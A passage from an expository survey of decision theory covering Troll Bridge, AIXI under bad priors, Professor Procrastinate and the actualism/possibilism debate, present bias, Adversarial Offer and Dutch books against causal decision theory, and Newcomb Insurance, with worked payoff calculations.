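Experimenting can also make a good act look bad. Suppose the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses as an experiment. An agent that learns only from results and starts out doubtful may never discover that it could cross safely on purpose, while one that starts out confident crosses safely every time. Demski doesn't count this as a true Troll Bridge, because the outcome depends on the agent's initial beliefs and there is nothing wrong with avoiding something that has hurt you every time.

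The original problem remains for an agent that both learns and reasons logically. According to Demski, who omits the proof, an exploring logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 points each time, until it finds the argument from Löb's theorem and stops crossing.

### Values that don't depend on dividing

Rabinowicz suggests that EDT could take conditional credences as basic instead of calculating them by division. They would then be defined even for acts the agent is certain it won't take. An agent certain of taking $5 could still be confident that it would get $10 given that it took the $10, but it could equally well be confident that it would get nothing. Like the rich trader's bets, a credence conditional on an act that never happens can't turn out wrong.

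The agent's respect for logic causes another problem. If it can prove that it won't take the $10, it can prove both "if I take $10, I get $10" and "if I take $10, I get nothing". It can't be certain of both outcomes given the same act, so it has to disregard some of its proofs when it considers that act, but it doesn't yet have a rule for choosing which ones. Soares and Fallenstein face the same question when they try to define logical counterfactuals, which describe what would follow if a program had a different output, and they find no satisfactory answer.

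Causal counterfactuals handle the original five-and-ten problem easily, since reaching for the other bill would cause the agent to get $10. They may also allow an agent to cross the bridge in the Troll Bridge problem. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski considers an agent whose beliefs about what *would* happen are basic and must satisfy only one firm condition: if the agent performs the act, what would happen must match what does happen. Such an agent can prove "if I cross, I get −10" and still expect that crossing would be worth 10. Step 2 of the Troll Bridge argument then fails, because the agent might have crossed on the basis of expected value.

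The drawback is that almost any counterfactual belief becomes permissible. Demski also argues that an agent can be Dutch-booked if its counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. He would therefore like the two to agree in every situation the agent actually faces, but allow them to differ inside a supposition. At the bridge, both expectations for crossing would be 10, and they would differ only on the supposition that Q is provable. This would block the proof without exposing the agent to the bets, but Demski says he has not yet constructed a theory that works this way.

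### A learner that never tests what it fears

An agent can also get stuck on a poor policy without knowing anything about its own choices. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for AIXI, an agent that starts with some credence in every environment a computer program could simulate. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is a weighted average of its future rewards.

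Leike and Hutter describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a particular policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. They call this punishment "hell". The policy can be any that a program could carry out, however foolish. They construct starting credences that favour this environment over the ordinary mixture of environments by a ratio of 1 to ε, where ε can be arbitrarily small.

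With ε = 0.01, the agent's credence in the threat is 100/101, or about 0.99. Following the policy never changes this credence, because both hypotheses predict the same observations for an agent that follows it. Departing from the policy can be worth at most 1/101 × 1 ≈ 0.0099, even if the ordinary environments would give the highest possible reward. So the agent follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

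The policy may be very poor. Someone could make AIXI predict only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, although guessing would get half of them right. The threat has no effect if the agent cares only about its next reward, and it weakens if the policy's expected future rewards become low enough. Otherwise the agent learns to predict its own policy's rewards accurately but never learns what rewards the alternatives would have given.

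Extra exploration helps here too. Leike and Hutter cite an exploring agent whose average performance approaches the best available from its situation, whatever its starting credences. But the agent has to try acts it considers very likely to be disastrous, and the best available performance may still be poor if it is already in a trap it can't leave.

Like the agent that leaves the $10, this one avoids an act because of a consequence it never observes. But AIXI is mistaken about the world. It believes in a punishment that doesn't exist, and a single departure followed by any reward at all would refute that belief. It has no self-model, and its hypotheses assign consequences to every possible act, so it never has to condition on something it knows to be false. The agent in the five-and-ten problem already knows exactly how the world works, so it has no such belief to correct.

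## Predicted later failures as a reason for acting badly now

An agent may also decline an act because it expects not to follow through. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave the standard example in 1986. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, but if he accepts, he will probably keep putting the review off until it is too late. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the case to a version Holly Smith published in 1978, in which a student needs comments on a paper.

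Suppose that accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting without writing is worth 0. If w is the probability that he writes the review if he accepts, then accepting is worth

10 × w + 0 × (1 − w) = 10w

He should accept if w is above 1/2 and decline if it is below.

CDT and EDT agree about this, because the writing comes after the acceptance and depends on it. They could disagree if accepting were also a sign of diligence, though the usual story includes no such correlation. Suppose Procrastinate thinks he is equally likely to be diligent or lazy, and would write with probability 0.8 if diligent and 0.1 if lazy. Under CDT, w is 0.45 and he should decline. But if diligent people accept such invitations twice as often as lazy ones, accepting would raise his credence that he is diligent to 2/3. Under EDT, w is then about 0.57 and he should accept.

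The threshold of 1/2 comes from the payoffs. *Probabilism* (2023) describes a doctor who can cure a patient with two injections, but would have only a 10% chance of giving the second after the first. Giving both injections is worth 10, and giving only the first, which would kill him, is worth −10,000. Starting the treatment is therefore worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10,000 = −8,999. If giving neither injection is worth 0, she shouldn't start unless she is about 99.9% sure of finishing. If the patient will otherwise die tomorrow, so that giving neither is worth −9,999, she should start even with a 10% chance of finishing. The paper bases this rule on the view that nothing settles a free choice in advance, but the arithmetic is the same if the probabilities only express the doctor's uncertainty about herself.

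### What he would do and what he could do

Moral philosophers usually assume that Procrastinate definitely would not write the review, although he could. Actualists judge an act by what the person would do afterwards, so they say he should decline. Possibilists judge an act by whether it is part of the best course of action the person could take over their life, so they say he should accept.

The main objection to possibilism is that it recommends foreseeable disasters. Even if the doctor would certainly not give the second injection, possibilism still requires her to give the first, which will kill the patient without the second. Possibilists answer that her unconditional duty is to give both, and that she may also have a conditional duty to give neither if she won't finish the treatment. This makes the view less alarming, but if she is certain she won't finish, she has to act on the conditional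 duty, which is the same act that actualism requires.

A friend who knows Procrastinate well would presumably advise him to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, replied that good advice can be false. If a child always does the opposite of what you say, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, you should tell him to turn left.

Actualism seems to let people escape their duties by having a bad character. A diligent professor would have to accept the invitation, while Procrastinate is excused because he is lazy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more extreme example, in which a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could easily kill nobody on either day, but according to actualism he should kill one today.

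Possibilism can be lenient too. Andy could play video games tonight and give money to charity tomorrow, so possibilism permits him to play. But he will give the money only if he spends tonight reading about the ethics of charity, so actualism requires him to read.

Jackson and Pargetter held that Procrastinate ought to decline, and also that he ought to accept and write. He can't do both, but in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they point out that if he did accept and write, it would be false that he would fail to write after accepting. He would then lose his reason for declining, and would have done everything he ought. A drawback of this answer is that someone who ought to do two things together may have no duty to do the first of them.

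Douglas Portmore takes a middle position, securitism, on which what a person should do depends on what he can secure now. Roughly, Procrastinate can secure the review if he could now form some intention, along with attitudes it would be reasonable for him to have, that would lead him to write it. If he would fail only because he would accept without intending to write, then forming that intention would be enough, so Portmore says that Procrastinate must accept and write. If no resolution he could make today would last until the deadline, he should decline.

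Maximizing expected value leads to similar advice if the list of acts is detailed enough. Suppose w is 0.1 if Procrastinate just says yes, but 0.8 if he also reserves two days for the work. The second option is worth 8 before subtracting the burden of reserving the days, so he should choose it if that burden is less than 3. If he has considered only the first option, his prediction that he will probably fail is a poor excuse for declining.

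Critics object that securitism still excuses anyone whose vices are too strong for a present resolution to overcome. Jacob Ross adds a case in which kidnappers will corrupt a woman. The best she can secure now is that in five years she will kill one person instead of two, although she will be able to avoid killing anyone when the time comes. Securitism implies that she ought now to kill one person in five years' time, but that she will then be obliged not to. Her prediction may be a good reason to take precautions today, but it seems wrong to conclude from it that she has a duty to kill.

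### Two reasons for betraying a friend

Stephen White invented the case of Pierre, who knows an embarrassing secret about a friend and is bad at keeping secrets. Pierre reasons that he will almost certainly reveal it eventually, so he may as well do it now, while it will get a laugh. White thinks this is plainly wrong.

Revealing the secret now may still have the higher expected value. Suppose Pierre values keeping it for good at 10, revealing it later at 0 and revealing it now at 1. If he has only a 5% chance of keeping it for good, staying silent today has an expected value of 0.5, so revealing it now is the better choice under both CDT and EDT.

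White proposes that people must not use their expected wrongdoing to gain benefits they would have to give up if they were better people. *Prediction and Decision* reports that he allows Pierre to reveal the secret now if Pierre would otherwise reveal it later, when that would cause much more harm. The payoffs could be the same whether acting now gains such a benefit or prevents greater harm, so a calculation that uses only payoffs can't distinguish the two cases.

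Schwenkler and Bierson explain the difference in *Rules, Rights, and Hedges* by the kind of duty involved. Promises, rules and rights exclude certain reasons altogether, rather than simply adding weight to one side of a decision. A friend's trust, for example, excludes getting a laugh as a reason for betrayal, so Pierre's chance of betraying his friend later doesn't matter. On the same grounds, Procrastinate may decline an invitation he is free to refuse. Once he has accepted, however, he can't drop the review for a more interesting project just because he is more likely to finish that project.

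Adding a large penalty for betrayal to Pierre's payoffs might capture this, but if the penalty is the same today and later, it hardly deters someone who is nearly certain to incur it anyway. Neither CDT nor EDT has a general rule against such excuses, so a lot depends on whether the forecast is correct.

### What settles the forecast

If Procrastinate is rational and his preferences don't change, he can't correctly predict that he will fail. Once he has accepted, writing is worth 10 and not writing is worth 0, so he will write. By backward induction, he should therefore accept. To expect failure, he must expect either to act irrationally or to change what he wants.

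Economists often explain procrastination by present bias, which means giving extra weight to whatever happens today. Suppose the review takes effort worth 12 and later brings benefits worth 22, which gives the total of 10. Procrastinate counts everything after today at half its value. When he receives the invitation, the effort and the benefits are both in the future, so he prefers writing to declining. When he sits down to write, the benefits count for only 11 and the effort counts for the full 12, so he doesn't write the review.

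A myopic Procrastinate accepts and gets 0. A sophisticated one foresees the change, declines, and gets 5. He would pay up to 5 in advance for a binding commitment to write, if one were available. According to *Getting Rational Now or Later*, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (1999) found in their model that people who foresee their lack of self-control procrastinate less than people who don't.

Strotz wrote in 1955 that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", in a passage Siniscalchi quotes. Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari extended this idea in 1973, treating each period's decision-maker as a separate player in a game. In an equilibrium of this game, each self does what it thinks best given how it expects later selves to respond, and those expectations are correct.

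Such an equilibrium can still be disappointing. Laibson (2015) models a person who is worse off for every day she leaves a task undone. She does it once the effort required falls below a certain level, but a different level would be better for her in the long run. She would like her later selves to use a better one, but knows they won't.

Changing preferences alone don't let a person choose between forecasts. With finitely many choices and no ties, backward induction still leaves only one correct forecast, even if the person dislikes it.

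### Optimism and pessimism that both come true

When there is no last choice, more than one forecast can be correct. Suppose a woman can exercise at a gym every day. Each session takes effort worth −6 to her that day and brings a benefit worth 10 the next. She too counts everything after today at half its value, so today's session is worth −6 + 5 = −1 to her, but each later session is worth half of 10 − 6, which is 2. Every night there is a 10% chance that the gym closes for good, so she can expect it to open on nine more days after today. Exercising on all of them would be worth 18 to her now.

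| What she expects of herself | Value of exercising today | Value of skipping today | Does it come true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She will never exercise, whatever she does today | −1 | 0 | yes |
| She will exercise every day from tomorrow, whatever she does today | 17 | 18 | no |
| She will exercise every day until she skips once, and then never again | 17 | 0 | yes |

If she is pessimistic, she skips today because one session isn't worth the effort, and she reasons the same way tomorrow. If she thinks a single lapse would end her training, she keeps exercising for as long as the gym is open. Both forecasts are correct, and even the threat in the third row is credible, because after a lapse she would become a pessimist and keep skipping, as she predicted.

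The optimism in the second row is self-defeating. If she is sure to start tomorrow anyway, she may as well skip today, and tomorrow she will think the same. To succeed, she has to believe that her lapses matter. *Prediction and Decision* defends this use of self-prediction, noting that confidence in one's future resolve can be a crucial reason to become a whistle-blower or adopt a child.

Without present bias, each session would be worth 4 on the day itself, and pessimistic predictions would never come true. A known closing date would rule out the successful kind of optimism. She would skip the last day whatever had happened before, so she would have no reason to exercise the day before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier day, including today.

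Even with a closing date, both forecasts can remain possible if there are ties. If the benefit of a session were 12, exercising on the last day would be worth exactly 0, so she could do it or not depending on her record. The day before, exercising would be worth 3 if it kept her record intact, so she would exercise. But a pessimist could still skip every day without making a mistake. Strotz's rule resolves such ties in favour of the earlier plan, which here means exercising. Siniscalchi explains that this tie-breaking assumption doesn't follow from correctly predicting one's own preferences.

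The problem also arises in models of saving. In *Consumption-Savings Decisions with Quasigeometric Discounting*, Krusell and Smith study people with a form of present bias and find a definite answer when the horizon is finite. When it is infinite, they can't rule out that two identical people in the same situation will make different decisions. Vieille and Weibull (2002) prove in *Uniqueness in Infinitely Repeated Decision Problems* that some endless problems have a single solution, even with present bias. Their result covers repetitions of the same decision, so it doesn't apply to the gym example, where the effort and the benefit come on different days. The opposite difficulty can arise with infinitely many options. In *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) build on an example of Peleg and Yaari's to show that Strotz's rule may not be well defined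 in that case.

In the gym example, the optimist's reasoning works under CDT only if a lapse would cause the later ones, perhaps by destroying her confidence. Suppose instead that she either has a strong will, and will exercise every day from tomorrow, or has a weak one and never will. Her choice today is evidence of which she has, but doesn't affect it. If she takes that evidence as conclusive, the expected value under EDT is 17 for exercising and 0 for skipping. CDT uses her present credence q that her will is strong, which gives 18q − 1 for exercising and 18q for skipping, so it recommends skipping.

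## How a seller who predicts the buyer profits from causal decision theory

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, a seller shows a buyer two closed boxes that cost $1 each, and he can buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be right. The buyer wants as much money as possible on average, and he has no coin or other random device whose result she can't predict.

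After subtracting the price, the buyer's payoffs are:

| | Seller expected box 1 | Seller expected box 2 | Seller expected no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If he buys box 1, it contains money only when the prediction was wrong, so his expected result is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. The same goes for box 2. EDT therefore recommends buying nothing.

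CDT doesn't treat the purchase as evidence about the prediction. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's credences that the seller expected him to buy box 1, box 2 or nothing. Then

U(buy box 1) = 3 × (p₀ + p₂) − 1

U(buy box 2) = 3 × (p₀ + p₁) − 1

The three credences add up to 1, so the two values add up to 1 + 3p₀, which is at least $1. At least one box is therefore worth $0.50 or more above its price, so CDT recommends buying a box whatever the buyer believes. Pearce's lemma gives the same result, because tossing a coin to pick a box dominates buying nothing.

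Suppose the buyer deliberates until he thinks he is equally likely to buy either box. He then expects to gain $0.50 from buying either one, although he will lose $0.25 on average. Once he has paid, the purchase is part of his evidence, so he agrees with the seller that his box is worth only $0.75. He could have foreseen that he would regret buying either box.

The seller doesn't need to be right 75% of the time. If her accuracy is a and the prize is X dollars, a CDT buyer will always buy when X/2 is more than $1, and she makes a profit on average when (1 − a) × X is less than $1. Both conditions hold when

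2 < X < 1 / (1 − a)

Some prize meets this condition whenever a is above 1/2. At 75% accuracy, any prize between $2 and $4 works. At 55%, the prize must be between $2 and about $2.22, and a prize of $2.10 earns her 5.5 cents per sale on average. A CDT buyer always buys one of the two boxes, so she can reach 50% accuracy by guessing at random and needs to do only slightly better than that.

### Paying on Monday to avoid Tuesday's offer

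The seller could try to turn this expected loss into a sure loss by letting the buyer return the box for a small fee. The buyer would want to return it, since he now thinks it is worth less than he paid. But if he knows about the returns policy in advance, he will foresee paying the fee for nothing and won't buy a box.

Oesterheld and Conitzer instead put the extra choice before the sale. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer she will cancel Tuesday's offer if he pays her $0.20. She hasn't tried to predict whether he will pay, and he can't bind himself on Monday to a choice on Tuesday. He would lose no money if he refused to pay and then bought nothing.

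A CDT buyer who practises sophisticated choice pays:

1. He predicts that he will buy a box on Tuesday if he gets the chance, though he may not know which one.
2. From Monday's point of view, that purchase is an event to predict, like the weather. He expects the seller to be right about it 75% of the time, so he expects to lose $0.25.
3. Paying costs only $0.20, so paying is better.

The sure loss comes from his forecast of his own choice. If he thought he would buy nothing on Tuesday with probability w, he would value keeping the offer open at −$0.25 × (1 − w), so he would pay to remove it only if he were more than 80% sure of buying a box. A myopic CDT buyer wouldn't pay on Monday, because he would intend to buy whichever box looked best and would expect to gain at least $0.50. He would then lose an average of $0.25 on Tuesday.

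Given what the buyer will do on Tuesday, paying on Monday is sensible. An agent that followed EDT on Monday but knew it would follow CDT on Tuesday would pay too. A seller who expects the buyer to buy a box on Tuesday would prefer him to refuse the Monday payment, since she would then make $0.25 on average instead of $0.20. The Monday payment matters because the buyer loses $0.20 wherever the money is.

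Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* describes a similar case. An agent chooses between two rooms. In the first, she gets $35. In the second, she can take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that contain $100 between them. If a reliable predictor expected her to take one of the boxes, it put all $100 in the other. If it expected her to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. Under CDT, at least one box always has an expected value of $50 or more, so a CDT agent in the second room would take a box and would almost always find it empty. She foresees this and chooses the first room for $35, although she could have had $40 for certain by taking the envelope.

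One possible defence of CDT treats the agent's earlier and later selves as two players in a prisoner's dilemma, who both choose reasonably but do badly together. Spencer accepts this defence for some sequences of choices, but not for this one. If the agent thinks the $100 is equally likely to be in either box, both selves value entering the second room and taking a box at $50, taking the envelope at $40 and entering the first room at $35. They agree on the value of every plan, so a conflict between them can't explain why the earlier self chooses the first room. She chooses it because CDT assigns a different value to taking a box when the agent is predicting that act than when she is choosing it.

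### Can the buyer keep the seller guessing?

A defender of CDT could reply that nobody can predict a CDT buyer well enough to exploit him. As soon as he leans towards box 1, box 2 looks better, and vice versa. *When to take one box, when to take two* applies this idea to a related problem, in which a person can keep changing her choice by pressing a button until a hidden timer runs out. Each time she settles on an option, the other looks better, so she presses the button again. Her final choice depends on exactly when the timer stops, which makes it effectively random. The paper concludes that a predictor could succeed only by simulating her thoughts, which is beyond present technology.

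This doubt is reasonable for a buyer who deliberates until the last second, but many people stop sooner or have habits they don't notice. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds against people by October 2020 and reportedly won 61% more often than it lost, or about 62% of the rounds that weren't ties. A seller with that accuracy could offer any prize between $2 and about $2.61. She might find a single sale harder to predict, because the program can study its opponent's earlier moves.

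The reply is much weaker if the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has a copy of its code, because she can run the copy and see which box it buys. A defender would then have to say that no such program can follow CDT, which Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory.

The buyer would do well if he could toss a coin that the seller couldn't predict. Unless she expected him to randomise and left both boxes empty, at least one box would contain $3, so a random pick would earn him at least $0.50 on average. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing the coin, as Dicing with Death showed. When CDT rates the boxes equally, it permits him to toss the coin or to take whichever box comes first alphabetically. The seller might be able to break the tie by always adding one cent to box 1.

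The seller needs a different method against a buyer who always randomises when he is indifferent. If she leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a coin toss, he may not buy either, since he will think both are probably empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore suggest that she could watch him choose and empty the boxes if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing the coin would then cause him to lose his dollar, so under CDT he should not toss it. He would still think that at least one box was worth buying, and would choose one in a predictable way.

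The seller could also raise the prize to make up for the buyer's fear that both boxes are empty. If he thinks there is a 1/2 chance of that, he must give one of the boxes at least a 1/4 chance of containing the prize, so he will buy if the prize is above $4. To profit from a prize that large, she needs to predict him correctly more than 75% of the time. Randomising can therefore make him harder to exploit, even when it doesn't protect him completely.

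If the buyer really is unpredictable, both versions of the scheme fail. He won't lose money on Tuesday, so he has no reason to pay on Monday.

### Why ratifiability doesn't help

An act is ratifiable if CDT still ranks it best once the buyer is confident of choosing it. Requiring the buyer to choose a ratifiable act doesn't lead him to refuse the boxes, because none of his options is ratifiable. If he is confident of buying one box, the other looks better. If he is confident of buying nothing, he should think that both boxes probably contain $3, so he would do better to buy one. For such cases, Skyrms suggested falling back on current expected value, which means buying a box.

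An unpredictable coin would make it ratifiable to buy each box with probability 1/2. The seller can prevent this by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will randomise. If he is confident that he will toss the coin, he will then think both boxes are empty and prefer to buy nothing. He could escape only by hiding that he was randomising. This again affects both versions, since he will pay on Monday whenever he expects to make a losing purchase on Tuesday.

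### Does the loss count against the theory?

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that defenders of CDT shouldn't dismiss both versions as artificial cases CDT wasn't meant to handle, because Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT's advantage over EDT. If CDT doesn't apply to predictable agents, those agents need some other theory.

Some replies work against only one version of the argument. A defender of CDT can answer the single offer by repeating Wells's point that calling the buyer's purchase an expected loss presupposes EDT. But this point doesn't justify the Monday payment, which leaves the buyer $0.20 poorer however the average is taken. It is also awkward for someone who follows CDT on both days, because on Monday CDT itself values Tuesday's purchase at −$0.25 and recommends paying to avoid it.

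A defender of CDT can instead say that changing one's mind over time isn't always irrational. Before a predictor examines her, a CDT agent would pay to commit to taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but afterwards she would take both. EDT has a similar problem when both boxes are transparent. Before looking inside, an EDT agent would pay to commit to taking one box, but would take both once she had seen the contents.

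Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that these changes of mind needn't be irrational, because in between, the CDT agent loses her influence over the prediction and the EDT agent sees what the boxes contain. Nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the prediction is already in place and the buyer learns nothing new about the boxes. Even if one accepted the defence, it wouldn't apply to the single offer, which involves only one choice.

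Another fix is for the buyer to follow the plan on Tuesday that he would have committed to on Monday. This can keep him from paying on Monday, but it makes no difference to the single offer.

### Cautious buyers

The derivation at the start assumed that the buyer has one exact credence in each prediction. He may not have good evidence for such exact credences, especially if, as Levi held, he can't assign probabilities to his own acts while deliberating. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a buyer who has a range of credences for each prediction and judges each option by its lowest expected value. The player who bet on amber and blue balls used the same rule when she didn't know the mix in the urn.

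Suppose the buyer's credence that a given box contains money ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. The lowest expected value of buying it is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so he buys nothing. He would also refuse to pay on Monday, because he would expect to turn down Tuesday's offer. In Newcomb's problem, he would still take both boxes, because taking both is worth $1,000 more than taking one under every credence in his range.

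The defence works only if the range of credences is wide enough. With a range of only 0.4 to 0.6, the lowest value of each box would be $0.20, so the buyer would buy one and lose $0.25 on average. To decline a possible $3 prize, he must include a credence below 1/3. If he were sure of buying a box, his credence that it held the prize would be 0.25, so a range that extends down to 0.25 gives each purchase the same value as EDT does. The cautious buyer therefore avoids the loss by considering the evidence that his choice provides, which CDT normally leaves out.

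The cautious buyer refuses both boxes, which some philosophers would consider irrational. When exactly one box is full, buying box 1 and buying box 2 are complementary bets, and these philosophers think a rational agent must accept one of any such pair at prices this favourable. Replacing exact credences with a range can also lead to a new unnecessary payment while preventing another. The urn player was willing to pay up to $16.67 to remove a bet she could have declined later, which is the same kind of payment the CDT buyer makes on Monday.

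A buyer with exact credences might decline because he dislikes risk. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, uses a form of CDT that starts from an option's worst outcome and gives less weight to the chance of something better, for example by squaring its probability. Suppose the agent in Spencer's second room has a credence of 0.5 that she was predicted to take the envelope and 0.25 in each of the other two predictions. Each box is then worth $31.25 to her, so she takes the envelope. If she expects to do this, she enters the second room instead of taking $35.

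The same rule can protect the buyer in Adversarial Offer. If he gives each box a 1/2 chance of containing money, he squares that chance and values the box at −$1 + 0.25 × $3 = −$0.25, so he declines both the boxes and the Monday payment. But if he thinks one box has more than about a 58% chance of containing money, he will buy it. The seller can also raise the prize. With a prize of $4.50, he values a box with a 1/2 chance of containing money at $0.125 after its price, and a seller who is right 80% of the time makes an average profit of $0.10. When the buyer squares the probabilities, the seller must therefore be right more than 75% of the time to be sure of both a sale and a profit, instead of only more often than chance.

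Solomon doesn't claim that such risk aversion is rational. Defenders of causal decision theory who think it is irrational can still say that it is common and explains why people prefer the envelope. But it doesn't explain why taking $35 seems wrong when $40 is available for certain. Borchert and Spencer's *Newcomb, Frustrated* combines Newcomb's problem with the case of the envelope and boxes to show how hard it is to defend both taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem and taking the envelope in the other case.

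### Betting against the gap between two expectations

Abram Demski argues that a bookie can exploit a CDT agent without predicting its choice. The bookie needs only an act that the agent might perform and whose causal expected value, U(A), differs from its conditional expected value, V(A). Buying box 1 is an example. For a buyer who thinks he is equally likely to buy either box, it has a causal value of $0.50 and a conditional value of −$0.25. The later version of Demski's argument then works like this:

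1. Before the choice, the bookie sells the buyer a bet for 20 cents. If he buys box 1, the bookie will pay him $0.50 minus whatever the purchase earns. He therefore wins $1.50 if the box is empty and loses $1.50 if it is full. If he doesn't buy box 1, nobody pays anything.
2. The buyer thinks there is a 1/2 chance that he will buy box 1, and a 3/4 chance that it will be empty if he does. The bet is worth 1/2 × (0.75 × $1.50 − 0.25 × $1.50) = $0.375 to him, so he accepts.
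3. As he chooses a box, the bookie offers to buy the bet back for 10 cents. If he is considering box 1, CDT gives it a 1/2 chance of being empty, which makes the bet worthless. If he is considering anything else, the bet won't pay. He sells it back whatever he chooses, and has lost 10 cents on the two trades.

In general, the bet is worth P(A) × |U(A) − V(A)| beforehand and nothing at the moment of choice. The agent knows both expected values and the probability of the act, so the bookie has no secret information. One could object that the agent has learned what it will do by the time it sells. Demski replies that someone who will want to sell a bet back no matter what she learns shouldn't have bought it.

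An agent that practises sophisticated choice and knows that the bookie will offer to buy the bet back can foresee losing 10 cents and refuse the bet, just as the buyer who knew about the returns policy refused to buy a box. In Demski's earlier version, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, the bookie avoids this problem by making the final offer whether or not the agent accepted the previous one.

The same change would repair the later version. At the moment of choice, the bookie could offer the buyer 10 cents to take the other side of the bet, whether or not he had bought the original bet. The buyer would accept, because under CDT that side would be worth zero to him. Beforehand, he would expect this to cost him $0.375 on average, so he would pay 20 cents for the original bet to cancel it out. He would therefore lose 10 cents for certain to protect himself from his own later choice, as he did on Monday.

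Demski replaced the earlier version partly because a commenter pointed out that a large enough side bet on an act could make that act the best choice, which would change what performing it was evidence of. In the later version, the bet is worth nothing to a CDT agent when it chooses, so the bet gives the agent no reason to change its act.

The argument also applies to Newcomb's problem, where no seller is trying to profit. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 0.1% chance of taking one box and that the predictor is right 90% of the time. One-boxing has a causal value of $100,800 and a conditional value of $900,000, so a bet on the difference is worth about $799 in advance. If the agent is certain it will take both boxes, the bet is worth nothing and the bookie can't exploit the agent. A CDT agent that knows how it chooses can have this certainty in Newcomb's problem, but not in Adversarial Offer,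 where being certain of buying one box would make it buy the other.

Demski's argument requires only that an agent's causal and conditional expectations agree for every act it might perform. He doesn't conclude that agents should follow EDT, and he thinks separate causal expectations may still be needed for problems like Troll Bridge. But a causal theory that met this requirement would differ greatly from ordinary CDT. Under such a theory, the buyer in Adversarial Offer would value each box at −$0.25 as long as he thought he might buy it. In Newcomb's problem, the theory would recommend one-boxing to any agent that trusted the predictor and gave both choices some probability, so its defenders would have to give up the dominance argument for taking both boxes.

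## How causal decision theory loses over two choices

The buyer who pays on Monday to avoid Tuesday's offer values the same purchase differently when he predicts it than when he makes it. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed traces such losses to a general feature of CDT. While an agent is choosing, CDT ignores what an act indicates about anything the act doesn't cause. Once the agent has acted, CDT treats the act as evidence at the next choice. Someone who sets the payoffs for both choices can therefore guarantee that the agent loses money. Ahmed concludes that CDT is wrong. He blames the idea that agents have a special perspective on acts they are considering, from which evidence that any observer could see is irrelevant or invisible.

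### Newcomb Insurance

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Ahmed adds a bet to a version of Newcomb's problem. The transparent box is empty. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. After choosing, but before seeing inside the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The agent knows these rules from the start.

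| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

An agent that practises sophisticated choice starts by evaluating the bet. If the predictor is right with probability r, betting "right" is worth 25r − 75(1 − r) = 100r − 75 dollars, and betting "wrong" is worth the negative of that. The agent therefore bets "right" whenever r is above 0.75. Suppose r is 0.9, so the agent bets "right".

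The agent now turns to the boxes, knowing how it will bet. If q is its credence that the predictor expected one box, then

U(one box) = 125q − 75(1 − q) = 200q − 75

U(both boxes) = 25

Taking one box is better if q is above 1/2. An agent confident of taking one box has q = 0.9 and values one box at $105 and both at $25, so it prefers one box. An agent confident of taking both has q = 0.1 and values one box at −$55 and both at $25, so it prefers both.

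Both resulting sequences are dominated. Whatever the predictor expected, taking both boxes and betting "wrong" pays $50 more than taking one box and betting "right", and taking one box and betting "wrong" pays $50 more than taking both boxes and betting "right".

Ahmed uses this case to challenge the dominance argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. That argument assumes that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. He thinks that any reason for this principle is equally a reason to apply it to sequences of choices, where CDT violates it. EDT also follows a dominated sequence, since it takes one box and bets "right", so the case doesn't favour EDT. Ahmed accepts this, because he aims to show that "you could have done better" is no objection to EDT in particular.

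In Newcomb Insurance, an agent that takes both boxes and bets "right" still gains $25, but Spencer describes a variant in which it is sure to lose money. The transparent box holds $10, and the opaque box holds $50 if the predictor expected the agent to take one box and a $50 debt if it expected the agent to take both. The bets are the same. Whatever the predictor expected, taking both boxes and betting "right" now loses $15, while taking one box and betting "wrong" would gain $25. A CDT agent takes both boxes unless it is more than 55% confident that the predictor expected it to take one, so an agent that starts out undecided takes the sure loss.

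### Psycho Insurance

Ahmed's own example of a sure loss involves a button. Pressing it costs $1 if the predictor expected the agent to press it, and earns $1 if not. The agent may then accept or refuse a bet that pays $0.50 if the prediction was right and costs $1.50 if it was wrong. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, sets out the four possible sequences:

| | Predictor expected a press | Predictor expected no press |
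|---|---|---|
| Press, accept the bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, refuse the bet | −$1 | $1 |
| Don't press, accept the bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Don't press, refuse the bet | $0 | $0 |

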